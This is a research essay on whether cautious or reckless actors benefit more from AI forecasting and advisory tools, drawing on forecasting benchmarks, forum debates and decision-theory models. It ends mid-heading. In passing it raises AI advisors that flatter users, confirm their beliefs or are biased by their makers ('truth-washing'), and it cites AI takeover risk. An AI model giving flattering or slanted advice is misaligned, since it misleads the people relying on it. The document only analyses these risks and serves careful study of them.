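# Whether cautious or reckless actors benefit more from AI judgment and decision aids

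## What the question means and what would answer it

AI decision aids are AI systems that inform a choice by forecasting events, playing out scenarios or giving advice. Suppose two organisations are each planning a hazardous project and ask the same AI tool how it will go. Both receive a forecast that the project will probably end in an accident that hurts people outside the organisation. One organisation stops, while the other asks the tool how to proceed faster. The first has made *deliberative use* of the tool, because it used the forecast to decide whether to pursue the project at all. The second has made *tactical use* of it, because it had already decided to go ahead and used the tool only to work out how.

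If this contrast is typical, better tools will help cautious people avoid mistakes and help reckless people carry out mistaken plans more efficiently. But it may not be typical, because reckless people might have the most to learn from a good forecast, while cautious people might already know most of what is in it.

### The tools

*Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research group concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, outlines three tools that the group thinks near-term systems could support. One would give forecasts on request. A user would type an ordinary question, and the system would make it precise enough to check later, look up how often comparable things have happened, search for other relevant information, and return a probability with an explanation.

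Early versions of these aids already exist. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one from the start-up FutureSearch about a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. He had to narrow the question to the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes it gave a 7% chance, on the grounds that more than 200 viruses cause colds, fifty years of vaccine work have failed, and few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness.

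Automated scenario planning would help a user compare courses of action. The user describes a situation and a proposed move, and the system simulates in text what might follow, hundreds of times. AI models play the main actors, and a "game master" model decides what happens next. The system then summarizes how likely the main outcomes are and what determined them. Forethought concedes that validation is hard, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 before that year arrives.

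The remaining sketch is automated open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of public information. A reader could click on any reported action or statement and get a report on the likely incentives behind it and the hidden facts that would matter. Because this tool examines other people's conduct, it could restrain an actor who never uses it, provided that the actor's critics have it. Forethought also warns that all three tools "could empower unsavoury actors as much as or more than society at large". *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers a wider range of tools, including fact-checkers and negotiation tools.

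### How good AI forecasters are now

On short-range questions about public events, the best AI forecasters are roughly level with the best human ones. In the newest comparison, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs ("bots") by 0.26 points a question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935; Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier the gap was 20.03 points. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus computes the score as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened. If the humans give the true outcome 50%, the bots trail by 20 points when they give it 41% and by 0.26 points when they give it 49.9%.

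In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion using a different benchmark. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human figures date from 2024 and come from individuals working largely alone, and that AI systems may be copying prediction market prices. The Metaculus rounds answer part of this objection. In spring 2026, when the gap was 1.25 points, the professionals forecast live and could discuss the questions with one another, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Good Judgment also objected that benchmark questions differ from the ones decision makers bring. This still applies to Metaculus, where a typical question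 is how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter.

The two organisations at the start asked what would happen *if they went ahead*, which is a harder kind of question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. On 1,459 questions from 36 papers, AI systems forecast the average effect of an intervention well, and they gave wider ranges where the effect was harder to predict. But economists had managed to measure the effects of these interventions, which makes them an easier test than a one-off hazardous project. Both human and AI forecasters have also underestimated the pace of AI progress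 year after year, which matters if the project itself involves developing AI.

### Cautious, reckless and power-seeking actors

In this report, a cautious actor is a person or institution that gives weight to possible harm, including harm to others, and will delay or stop because of it. A reckless actor goes ahead despite serious risk to others. The philanthropists who hope to end the common cold are taking a long shot, but they are not reckless in this sense, because if they fail they will mostly have lost their own money. A study that counted every low-odds venture as reckless would put some actors in the wrong group.

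How much a forecast can reduce recklessness depends on the cause. Overconfidence is a mistaken belief, and accurate information could correct it, at least in someone willing to listen. An actor under competitive pressure can believe the forecast completely and still take the risk because they expect a rival to go ahead anyway. An actor who is indifferent to the harm has no reason to change course when a forecast predicts it. 80,000 Hours guesses that malice is uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or from a failure to find a better solution. To the extent that this guess is right, better information could make many reckless actors more careful.

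A power-seeking actor aims to control others, which is different from being reckless. A general planning a coup, for example, has every reason to want an accurate estimate of how many units will follow him, and he will call the coup off if the number is low. He may use forecasts well, accepting bad news patiently and revising his plans quickly, and the better he listens, the more dangerous he becomes. Some power-seekers are also reckless, but evidence about one group does not carry over to the other. If reckless actors turned out to ignore good advice, that would not show that the general would ignore it too.

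Personality psychologists make a similar distinction between individuals. *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, a study of status-seeking and dark personality traits, lists planfulness as a component of Machiavellianism, the disposition to manipulate people coldly, but characterises psychopathy by callousness and recklessness. *Validation of Two Short Personality Inventories Using Self-Descriptions in Natural Language* also contrasts impulsive people high in psychopathy with more socially skilled manipulators. The traits correlate, and a ministry or a company has no personality in this sense, so the parallel shows only that someone can be ruthless without being rash.

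### Four stages at which actors can differ

An actor first has to get a tool, and *access* seems to depend more on money than on temperament. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a human superforecast costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The same article supposes that start-ups with hedge funds and governments as clients charge more. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen said that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers because they can move fast on anything that might make money.

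The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* defines *adoption* as the decision by an individual, team or firm to use a technology, which is different from the technology being available. In an organisation, somebody has to make that decision and answer for it. Forethought points out that a tool may be good for the organisation and still go unused unless someone stakes their reputation on it. Presumably that person takes a greater risk where the chief executive dislikes bad news.

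*Heeding* means changing a decision because of what the tool has shown, above all when the finding is unwelcome. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that using forecasts may now be a harder problem than producing them. Psychologists have a measure that comes close to heeding, the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

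Someone who first puts the risk of an accident at 20%, hears a forecast of 70% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.2. Moving all the way to 70% would give a weight of 1. The formula measures changes in belief, which is only part of what determines a decision. A manager who fully accepts the 70% forecast but launches anyway would also score 1, despite not heeding the forecast.

The last stage is the *effect on others*, which heeding advice does not guarantee. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people, in which 75% of those who discussed a personal matter with an AI system later reported following its advice. They had no better lasting well-being than people who had merely chatted with one. Since advice can fail to help even the people who follow it, we can't assume that it helps third parties.

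Cautious and reckless organisations can differ in how often they adopt a tool and how often they follow its advice, yet change their decisions at the same rate. For example, if 30% of cautious organisations adopt a tool and half of those follow its advice, while 60% of reckless organisations adopt it and a quarter of those follow its advice, the tool changes the decisions of 15% of each group. But 45% of the reckless organisations would then have a capable tool and an unchanged plan, compared with 15% of the cautious ones, and could use the tool to carry out that plan. Neither a survey of adoption nor an experiment on advice-taking would show this.

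### Who benefits, and by whose count

*Private benefit* is what the user gains, judged by the user's own aims. It can be large while everyone else gains little or nothing. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94m in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Apart from fees, other bettors lost what he won, and the public got at most slightly more accurate prices.

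Some invented figures show how far the two counts can diverge. Suppose the hazardous project has a 40% chance of success, worth $20m to the organisation, and a 60% chance of an accident that costs the organisation $5m and outsiders $100m. The organisation's expected profit is $8m minus $3m, or $5m, while outsiders' expected loss is $60m. An organisation that looks only at its own accounts will therefore go ahead even if it has an accurate forecast and believes it.

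With the tool, the cautious organisation decides to stop, which gives up its $5m and spares outsiders an expected $60m. The reckless one uses the tool to finish sooner, which raises the value of success to $25m and adds $2m to its expected profit. If haste does not make an accident more likely, outsiders are no better or worse off. A study that counted only profits would record the tool as a loss for the cautious organisation and a gain for the reckless one. If it counted the effects on everyone, nearly all the benefit would come from the cautious organisation's use of the tool. Profits also don't fully measure how the cautious organisation itself fares, because avoiding harm is one of its aims and it may be content to give up the $5m.

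### What studies can measure

Researchers seldom measure recklessness directly. They measure traits that may accompany it, such as power over other people, confidence in one's own judgement, the riskiness of a bank's business, or a firm's position against its competitors. Each of these can be present without recklessness. A powerful person may be scrupulous. A confident person may be right, in which case ignoring advice is sensible, and a wrong estimate in a laboratory usually hurts nobody else. Bank risk is a closer proxy because depositors and taxpayers can bear part of the loss, but a bank may also take large risks openly and hold enough capital to cover them. A firm that trails its rivals feels competitive pressure that can produce recklessness, but it may resist that pressure.

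In historical cases, it is easy to label an actor reckless, but people usually do so after it has failed. If ten firms each take a 10% risk of disaster, on average nine avoid it and people call them bold. The tenth looks reckless, and investigators search its files and find a warning that somebody ignored. Nobody searches the other nine firms' files, which may contain similar warnings. A collection of famous disasters will therefore make it seem that reckless actors ignore advice more than others do, even if everyone ignores it equally. It is also circular to class actors as reckless because they ignored warnings and then report, as a finding, that reckless actors ignore warnings. Researchers have to base the classification on something they observed before the warning arrived.

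Comparisons between users and non-users are subject to *selection effects*, differences that existed before anyone used the tool. Suppose careful firms have accidents on 5% of their projects, careless firms have them on 10%, and only the careful firms buy a forecasting tool. Even if the tool were worthless, its buyers would have accidents half as often per project as the other firms.

The bias can also run the other way if firms buy forecasts once they are already in trouble. Researchers who want to measure a tool's effect usually deal with selection by offering the tool at random. But a randomised trial that gives the tool to everyone in one group can't show who would have chosen to adopt it, which is part of the question here.

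A direct test would therefore need two parts. Researchers would first measure how much weight a range of organisations give to harming others, then record which ones sought out a tool when all could afford it. Next they would supply forecasts at random, including some unwelcome ones, and record what each organisation decided and what happened to people outside it. Such a test would be hard to run because the organisations most worth studying are the least likely to sign up.

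## The arguments for and against a safety advantage

Without such a test, the claim that better advice favours careful actors has to rest on argument. *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* (Chris Leong, 2024), which won third prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, argues for it directly. Leong writes that leading AI companies are aiming for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate. He thinks this would probably end in catastrophe, partly because it favours irresponsible actors, who gain resources by racing ahead while responsible actors need time to work out how to act well.

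Leong instead proposes a "wisdom explosion", a similar feedback loop in which wisdom grows in a group of people and AI systems working together, perhaps across several organisations. He defines "wisdom" loosely. As an example, he imagines AI safety groups that plan and coordinate wisely and persuade others without manipulating them. A forecasting tool is much narrower and can be accurate without being wise, so parts of his argument apply poorly to it.

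Leong claims that reckless actors are less likely to want wisdom tools, worse placed to build them and less likely to know how to use them. He adds that they might ignore the tools' answers, and that if they listen, they may reform. He gives each claim only a line or two, so most of the testing remains to be done.

### Wanting the tools

Leong's reason for low demand is that reckless actors care less about wisdom and would have to give up some work on flashier capabilities to get it. *How might better collective decision-making backfire?* (Dawn Drescher, 2020) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how tools for group decisions could do harm. Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, made a similar claim in reply, that people with good values seem quicker to adopt better tools. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, had taken up forecasting and probabilistic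 estimates when most other groups had not.

One movement is weak evidence, and Drescher suggested another explanation for it, that every group may use the tools that serve its goals. In that case, a group with bad aims and similar incentives would use them too. Drescher also wondered whether villains would struggle to hire, since people who can run these tools can usually find decent work elsewhere. But a socially skilled narcissist can recruit good people by appealing to their morality.

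Incentives may also change as the tools improve. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden guesses that few professions have adopted forecasting methods because the methods don't help enough for an outsider who uses them to beat an experienced professional who doesn't, and because professional cultures change slowly. He expects AI to bring advantages large enough to create strong incentives to switch. If he is right, a company in a race will want good forecasts to gain a competitive advantage, whether or not it values wisdom.

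80,000 Hours expects the market to produce forecasting tools for financial trading by default, but sees much less commercial pressure to build tools for reasoning about ethics. Leong's claim is therefore most plausible for tools that help people question their aims, and weak for tools that predict what a competitor will do next month.

### Building them

Leong also thinks a team needs some wisdom to start with ("garbage in, garbage out"). Because the human operators are part of the system, a reckless team would take longer or need more capable AI.

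This seems to conflict with other claims in the essay. To show that a wisdom explosion is feasible, he suggests that the starting bar may be low, mostly a matter of not being too ideological to change course, and that fairly weak AI models might be enough. But the lower the bar, the more of the reckless teams will meet it, and more teams can afford weaker models. He also expects AI capabilities to spread through open-source work, publication and espionage, and he gives no reason why wisdom tools wouldn't spread too. Reckless actors could then copy or rent these tools without having the judgement needed to build them.

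Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* raises a further problem, which is that any head start responsible actors gain from good judgement would shrink as AI takes over research and development. In its example, building good software to track misinformation currently takes editorial judgement and knowledge of the subject, which responsible actors tend to have more of. As AI does more of the development, computing power matters more, and both responsible and reckless actors can buy that.

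How much it shrinks should depend on whether the builders can check the tool's quality automatically. Forecasts are easy to check because events either happen or don't, so a developer with enough computing power can keep whichever versions score well. Conceptual research is much harder to check. Forethought points out that people are bad at telling an explanation that clarifies from one that merely satisfies, so a developer can easily train a system to please its users without noticing. A team with poor judgement would presumably make this mistake more often. Leong's point about builders is therefore strongest for tools that give something like wisdom, and weakest for the forecasting tools that are most readily available now.

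### Asking and listening

Leong doubts that a reckless actor would know what to do with a tool even if it got one, though he concedes that a more capable system could help the actor work out what to ask. The forecasting tool that Forethought sketches would do some of this by suggesting related questions and pointing out early signs to watch for. A firm that asked only how fast it could finish might then also learn about the accident risk.

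It might still ignore the warning, for a reason given in Finnveden's essay. People who think their beliefs are true naturally assume that a powerful new method will support those beliefs, so they back it. Once they learn that it will contradict them, they may oppose it. An AI system that flatters its users could avoid contradicting them at all.

But this applies to people in general. A safety group may dismiss a forecast that the danger it campaigns against is small, just as a company racing to build AI may dismiss a forecast of disaster. This tendency gives cautious actors an advantage only if reckless actors hear unwelcome answers more often or take them worse. Reckless actors seem likely to hear them more often on questions of risk, since their plans carry serious risks. We would need evidence about how people respond to advice to know whether they also take them worse. Finnveden is fairly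 hopeful, and thinks people often choose the truth when someone presents the choice clearly enough.

*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* raises a further problem for tools that offer wisdom. The essay treats wisdom as closer to intuition than to careful reasoning, so it is easy to state but hard to justify, and the listener has to take it on faith. It favors AI systems that reason carefully in steps a human can check. A reckless manager will find it easier to dismiss unexplained advice than a calculation that includes an accident rate, though some managers will dismiss both.

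Leong's most optimistic claim is that reckless actors who gain wisdom from the model may see their own foolishness, and then delete the model, hand it to someone more responsible or try to become more responsible themselves. This could happen to an overconfident actor, but probably not to one who never cared about the harm.

In Leong's account, reckless actors either ignore the tool or learn from it, and neither outcome is very alarming. He leaves out a third, in which a user ignores the accident forecast but follows the advice on how to finish three months early. Tactical use is dangerous because of this selectivity, and a forecasting tool makes it easy because its answers come separately. Perhaps real wisdom would be harder to split up in this way, since it would include some sense of which aims are worth having.

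Responsible actors could also use wisdom tools to persuade reckless ones, and Leong hopes they would do this without manipulation. This part of his case has the advantage of not requiring reckless actors to seek out a tool themselves, though they would have to listen to the people who have one.

### When wisdom and responsibility come apart

Leong divides actors into the "responsible & wise" and the "irresponsible & unwise". He admits that the two qualities "don't always line up" and defends the pairing as a simplification, but nearly every step of his argument depends on the irresponsible actor also being unwise.

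The general planning a coup, for example, is irresponsible but shrewd, so most of Leong's reasons for expecting reckless actors to fall behind do not apply to him. The hope that such actors will reform might apply, but the general is unlikely to conclude that he never really wanted power.

The opposite mismatch is a group that means well but judges badly. The forum user DonyChristie warned in reply to Drescher that better collective decisions could help a group act more effectively against people it hates. DonyChristie believed that people commit their worst violence in groups that think they are doing good. Such a group might eagerly adopt a forecasting tool and follow it closely, while its members sincerely saw themselves as responsible actors.

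### A larger set of methods

Drescher's own answer to the forum question is about unscrupulous people, who may be reckless or cautious. Tools for better decisions can probably serve any aim, so unscrupulous people can use them too. Drescher then argues that they may benefit more than scrupulous people. The ethical, legal and cooperative ways to reach a goal are only some of the possible ways, so someone willing to use any of them should find the goal at least as easy to reach as someone who keeps to the ethical, legal and cooperative ones.

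An unscrupulous actor has more options than a scrupulous one and so, before counting any punishment, does at least as well with the tool. But the same is true without the tool, so having more options doesn't determine who gains more from it. Suppose the tool raises the value of the best lawful option from 5 to 8, and the value of the best option of any kind from 7 to 9. The scrupulous actor gains 3 and the unscrupulous actor gains 2, although the unscrupulous actor still ends up ahead.

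Other invented figures give other results:

| What the tool improves | Best lawful option | Best unlawful option | Scrupulous actor gains | Unscrupulous actor gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, lawful options more | 5 → 8 | 7 → 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Lawful options only | 5 → 8 | 7 → 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Both, unlawful options more | 5 → 6 | 7 → 10 | 1 | 3 |

When the tool improves only lawful options, the unscrupulous actor switches from an unlawful plan worth 7 to a lawful one worth 8. The actor gains little, but everyone else may benefit a great deal from the switch. Drescher's conclusion holds when the tool is mainly good at finding or improving methods that only unscrupulous people would use, such as ways to deceive a regulator. The comparison therefore depends on what the tool is good at, which cannot be inferred from the size of the two sets.

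Drescher mentions some reasons why the danger may be smaller than it looks. The police and the courts hinder many unscrupulous aims. Tools that work better with more contributors are risky for conspirators, because every new member is a possible whistleblower. That risk applied to the collaborative modelling Drescher had in mind in 2020, but it applies much less to an AI advisor that one person can consult alone.

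A narcissistic leader may also refuse a collaborative tool because it threatens his authority. The narcissism that makes him dangerous would then keep him from benefiting, much as Leong hopes. But Drescher also saw that the tool might please him. If all opinions have to go through a common system, dissenters may find it harder to act on their own views and prove him wrong, and he can use the system to silence them. A private AI advisor threatens him even less, since he can dismiss an answer he dislikes without anyone else knowing what it was.

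### Error and malice

Even if all these objections are correct, better tools should still do more good than harm if few people intend harm. 80,000 Hours takes this view. Its examples of harmful error are companies that pollute rivers and governments that start unnecessary wars, which it attributes to failures of fact-checking, prediction, negotiation or something similar.

Some of the examples involve failures of coordination rather than ordinary errors. A company may know exactly what its waste does to a river and discharge it anyway, because cleaning it would cost money and the people downstream can't make it pay. A better forecast of the damage would not fix that. War is a mixed case. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often fight even when a settlement would leave everyone better off, because they struggle to share information or to make commitments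 that others can rely on. A good forecast might help with the first problem. The second calls for something like a tool that verifies compliance, which 80,000 Hours also wants people to build.

80,000 Hours concludes that decision tools will prevent bad outcomes "more often than they'll enable them", but rare acts can do most of the damage. Suppose that 95 of every 100 harmful decisions are mistakes that each do one unit of harm, and the other five are malicious and do 50 units each. A tool that prevents a fifth of the mistakes prevents 19 units of harm. If it also makes the malicious acts a tenth more harmful, it adds 25 units, so total harm rises even though the tool prevented 19 bad outcomes and enabled no new ones. These figures are made up, and nobody knows the real ones, but 80,000 Hours mentions a power grab as the extreme case, and one successful power grab would outweigh a great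 many avoided mistakes.

The danger that worries Finnveden most is an AI takeover. He argues that hardly any powerful people want AI to take control from humanity or want humanity to go extinct, and he thinks most of the risk comes from "unforced errors" by people who underestimate it. His subjective estimate is that reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve the chance of a takeover. This reasoning is stronger than the general claim about malice because a takeover would hurt the reckless developer along with everyone else, so even a selfish developer who believed the forecast would have a reason to stop. In the hazardous project from the previous section, outsiders bore nearly all the harm, so believing the forecast did not by itself give the organisation a reason to stop.

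This also reverses part of Leong's argument. If reckless developers are mostly people who underestimate a danger to themselves, they have more to learn from good advice than cautious developers, who already believe in the danger. On this view, reckless developers fail to benefit because, as Finnveden also observes, people turn against methods that contradict them.

### Who gets the best tools

Money, as well as temperament, could decide who benefits. Forethought suggests that the tools could make it easier for people to find plans that serve them at everyone else's expense. It also suggests that if forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing, the richest actors could buy the best forecasts, use them to outmanoeuvre or manipulate others, and spend their gains on still better forecasts.

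This can be consistent with Forethought's claim that computing power is more evenly available than editorial judgement, because computing power may be spread fairly evenly between responsible and irresponsible actors but very unevenly between rich and poor ones. A rich, reckless company would benefit both because it no longer needs the judgement it lacks and because it can afford more of the computing power that replaces it.

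To deal with this, Drescher suggested marketing the tools mainly to charities, social enterprises and democratic governments. In the same thread, Nuño Sempere instead suggested ways to keep them within an altruistic community, such as heavy jargon or a tradition of passing them from master to student. Drescher liked the idea of a lineage but thought that a collaborative tool would lose many of its benefits if it were kept secret. A commercial AI forecaster would also be hard to keep secret, since start-ups already sell several.

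80,000 Hours and Forethought favour wide access, so that no single group gets far ahead. Finnveden thinks that for very powerful tools, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get access at about the same time, so that each can check the others. A government that has the tool a year before the opposition could use that year to make sure the opposition never catches up. Even with wide access, some groups may coordinate before others do. 80,000 Hours quotes Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who argues that universal coordination would be good but that individual steps towards it may not be. A tool that helps five companies cooperate may help them form a cartel, and their customers would also need to organise to restore the balance.

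### Advisors that everyone trusts

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber hopes that wide access to AI advisors could restrain everyone. He supposes that people trust the advisors, that the advisors deserve that trust because they use reliable methods, and that different advisors share enough of those methods to trust one another's reasoning. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is dangerous, the advisors would tell their users so, and humanity could coordinate to avoid it. He insists that nobody should build this conclusion into the advisors, because an advisor with a fixed answer would lose the trust that the plan depends on.

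He describes two scenarios. In one, ordinary people around the world learn from their advisors that they stand to lose from a race to superintelligence. Each also knows that the others have equally good advisors and will reach the same view, so people who had kept quiet speak up, and a global supermajority halts the race. In the other, advisors help governments understand what their rivals can do and how they will react, so governments are less likely to blunder into a conflict. The advisors also propose hardware and institutions for checking that everyone keeps an agreement.

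The public version is attractive because it doesn't require the reckless developer to heed the advice. Voters, regulators and customers heed it, and the developer has to deal with them. But their shared opinion must somehow influence the people running the race, and Goldhaber says little about how it would where those people do not answer to the public. The developer can also offer its own advisor, whose advice is that the danger is exaggerated. Goldhaber calls this "truth-washing" and lists it among his doubts, along with advisors that confirm each user's beliefs and subtle bias from companies with a stake in the answer. Any of these would leave people with different advisors and no common view.

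The governmental version has a problem that appears in another of Drescher's answers, which borrows a game from the decision theorists Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. One player can predict the other perfectly. The other player knows this and writes 9. The predictor foresees this and can do no better than write 1, so the worse forecaster gets $9 and the better one gets $1.

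A cautious government with excellent foresight could end up in the predictor's position. If it sees that a reckless rival will press on whatever happens, its best response may be to give way, so the rival gains from being known not to listen. As a remedy, Drescher suggests that the predictor commit to writing 5 and make this known well before the game. Goldhaber's plan may also depend on acting early, with the agreements and the means of checking them in place before any government has committed itself to not giving way.

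### Whether the tools would speed up AI

Goldhaber's last doubt is that trustworthy advisors may take longer to build than systems that are merely smarter. Leong was more hopeful. He argued that work on wisdom would probably do less to advance dangerous capabilities, because many of the wisest people aren't exceptionally intelligent, so a wise system might not need a very powerful model. But he conceded in a footnote that OpenAI's o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer, had made this less likely.

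Leong is more worried in later comments, where he writes that most wisdom capabilities "might be acceleratory", although he wonders whether this matters if AI systems are already improving themselves. Elsewhere he names two criticisms of the plan that trouble him deeply. One is that it would have been a great plan for November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The other is that the work might remove a key bottleneck for AI capabilities. For example, if AI research lacks good judgement about which experiments to run, a tool that supplies it will help laboratories racing to build more capable AI, including those with no interest in being wise about anything else.

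80,000 Hours has a similar worry about forecasting, which could make AI systems better at planning. It replies that a few projects would have a very small effect next to the billions of dollars that companies already spend on AI, and that some acceleration could be worth accepting for much better decisions. The comparison with spending is persuasive about hype and investment but less so about a bottleneck, where a small addition can matter a great deal if it supplies what was missing. 80,000 Hours also advises developers to choose safer applications, such as fact-checkers, over tools that rely on strategic planning. That would reduce the danger, but an organisation can't use a fact-checker to forecast the likely outcome of its hazardous project.

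## What formal models predict

In the simplest case, where one person decides and nobody else reacts, decision theory implies that a free forecast never leaves its user, even a reckless one, worse off by the user's own expectations. This holds whatever the user wants.

### A lone decision maker

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell ranked sources of information by how useful they are for making decisions. Forecast A is more informative than forecast B if, in every possible decision, someone with A can do at least as well as someone with B. Blackwell proved that this is true whenever B amounts to A with noise added. He also proved the converse for questions with two possible answers, and completed the general case in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). Having no forecast is equivalent to having one that is pure noise, so any forecast is at least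 as good as none. The intuition, given in *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025), is that people can ignore information that doesn't improve their decision.

The hazardous project from the start of this report shows what this means for a reckless actor. It has a 40% chance of success, worth $20m to the organisation, and a 60% chance of an accident that costs outsiders $100m. Suppose the organisation already knows these odds. It can now get a forecast of how this particular project will turn out, and the forecast is right 80% of the time, whichever way things go. What the organisation does depends on how much of the accident it would pay for itself:

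| Accident's cost to the organisation | Without the forecast | With the forecast | Organisation's expected gain | Outsiders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | Goes ahead | Goes ahead even if warned | $0 | $60m → $60m |
| $5m | Goes ahead | Stops if warned | $0.8m | $60m → $12m |
| $15m | Stays out | Goes ahead unless warned | $4.6m | $0 → $12m |
| $105m (counts outsiders' losses as its own) | Stays out | Stays out | $0 | $0 → $0 |

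No organisation loses by having the forecast, as Blackwell's result requires, but outsiders can gain or lose. They gain a great deal when the organisation has $5m at stake, because the forecast leads it to abandon most of the projects that would have hurt them. They lose when it has $15m at stake, because it would not have risked the costs to itself without the forecast, but is confident enough to go ahead with it. The fully cautious organisation gains nothing from the forecast, and would need one that was right about 89% of the time before it could ever safely proceed.

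If a free forecast can't hurt, an actor who refuses one must have a reason that Blackwell's setting leaves out, or must think the forecast worthless. Overconfidence can make it seem worthless. Suppose an organisation is mistakenly 99% sure that its project will succeed, and the same tool warns of an accident. If the organisation applies Bayes' rule correctly, it will put the risk at only 3.9% and go ahead. It has no reason to pay for the tool, because a warning wouldn't change its decision.

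An organisation may also refuse a forecast so that it can later deny that it knew of the risk. Suppose a court would add $2m to the damages if an accident followed a written warning. This would not deter the organisation with $5m at stake from getting the forecast, because it stops when warned. The one with $1m at stake would go ahead even after a warning, so the forecast would add almost $1m to its expected damages without changing its decision, and it does better to refuse.

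Having rivals can give an actor another reason to avoid a forecast. In the number game from the previous section, the player who could predict the other did worse. An actor might also avoid a forecast to stay committed to a plan, for example if a manager fears that bad news would make the team abandon one it should finish.

Finally, Blackwell assumed that users know how reliable the forecast is. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko show that information of uncertain quality can have negative value for some people who dislike unknown probabilities, and they cite an experiment in which most people with this dislike behaved as if the information had negative value. This dislike is different from concern for others, but it seems at least as likely in a cautious actor as in a reckless one. It could therefore discourage some cautious actors from using AI forecasts, whose reliability on unusual questions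 is often unknown.

### When any one of several actors can go ahead

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any member of a group can take an action alone, the group will act too often, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it. This happens even if everyone means well and nobody leans towards optimism on average. Their example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had some rabbits shipped from England and released in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

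In one model, each actor's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error, independent of the other actors' errors. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The chance that at least one actor wrongly goes ahead is then 50% with four actors and 58% with five.

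To see who most needs a decision aid, suppose that one of the five actors is reckless because it is overconfident, and its estimates are too high by 1 on average. The aid halves every user's random error and also removes the reckless actor's bias.

| Who uses the aid | Chance that each cautious actor acts | Chance that the reckless actor acts | Chance that someone acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16% | 50% | 75% |
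| The four cautious actors | 2% | 50% | 54% |
| The reckless actor | 16% | 2% | 51% |
| All five | 2% | 2% | 11% |

In a model with four cautious actors and one reckless one, giving the aid to the reckless actor does slightly more good than giving it to all four cautious ones. Giving it to everyone does far more good than either, because a single unaided actor can take the harmful action even when the others refrain. If only the cautious actors adopt the aid, the harmful action still happens more than half the time.

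Aiding one reckless actor lowers the chance of action slightly more than aiding four cautious ones. With a fifth cautious actor, aiding the cautious group does more, lowering the chance to 55%, compared with 59% for aiding the reckless one. Cautious actors make mistakes too, and in a large enough group their mistakes add up to more than one reckless actor's.

The result also depends on the aid correcting the bias. If it made the reckless actor's estimates more precise but left them too high by 1, that actor would still go ahead half the time, as often as without the aid. An AI system that flatters its users might do this by giving a detailed estimate that starts from the user's own optimism. The aid can make things worse if the actor is indifferent to harm rather than mistaken about it. Suppose the action is worth +1 to an actor that ignores the effects on everyone else. Random errors would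 stop that actor from going ahead 16% of the time without the aid, but only 2% of the time with it.

Assuming independent errors probably overstates the risk. If all five actors adopted the same AI forecast as their own estimate, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance that someone acted would be 2% instead of 11%. But this requires the reckless actor to trust the same forecast as everyone else.

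Cautious actors can also protect the group without a better forecast by demanding more evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an experienced auction bidder, who bids below their own estimate because the winner is usually whoever overestimated the most. In a version of their model where good and bad actions are equally common, the best threshold for acting rises from 0 for a single actor to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly take the unilateralist's curse to apply to every kind of agent, when it affects those who act on their first estimate without considering why nobody else has acted.

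If the four cautious actors in the example raised their threshold to 1, the chance of action would fall to 54%, the same as when they use the aid. But if the action were good, with a true value of +1, an actor with the higher threshold would take it only half the time, while an actor with the aid and the ordinary threshold would take it 98% of the time.

The main objection to the theory is that acting alone has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede history may not support their call for more conformity. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disapproved. This is a good objection to a norm of deferring to the group, but a much weaker one to better forecasts, which make people more likely to act when they should.

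### When the aid helps with the execution

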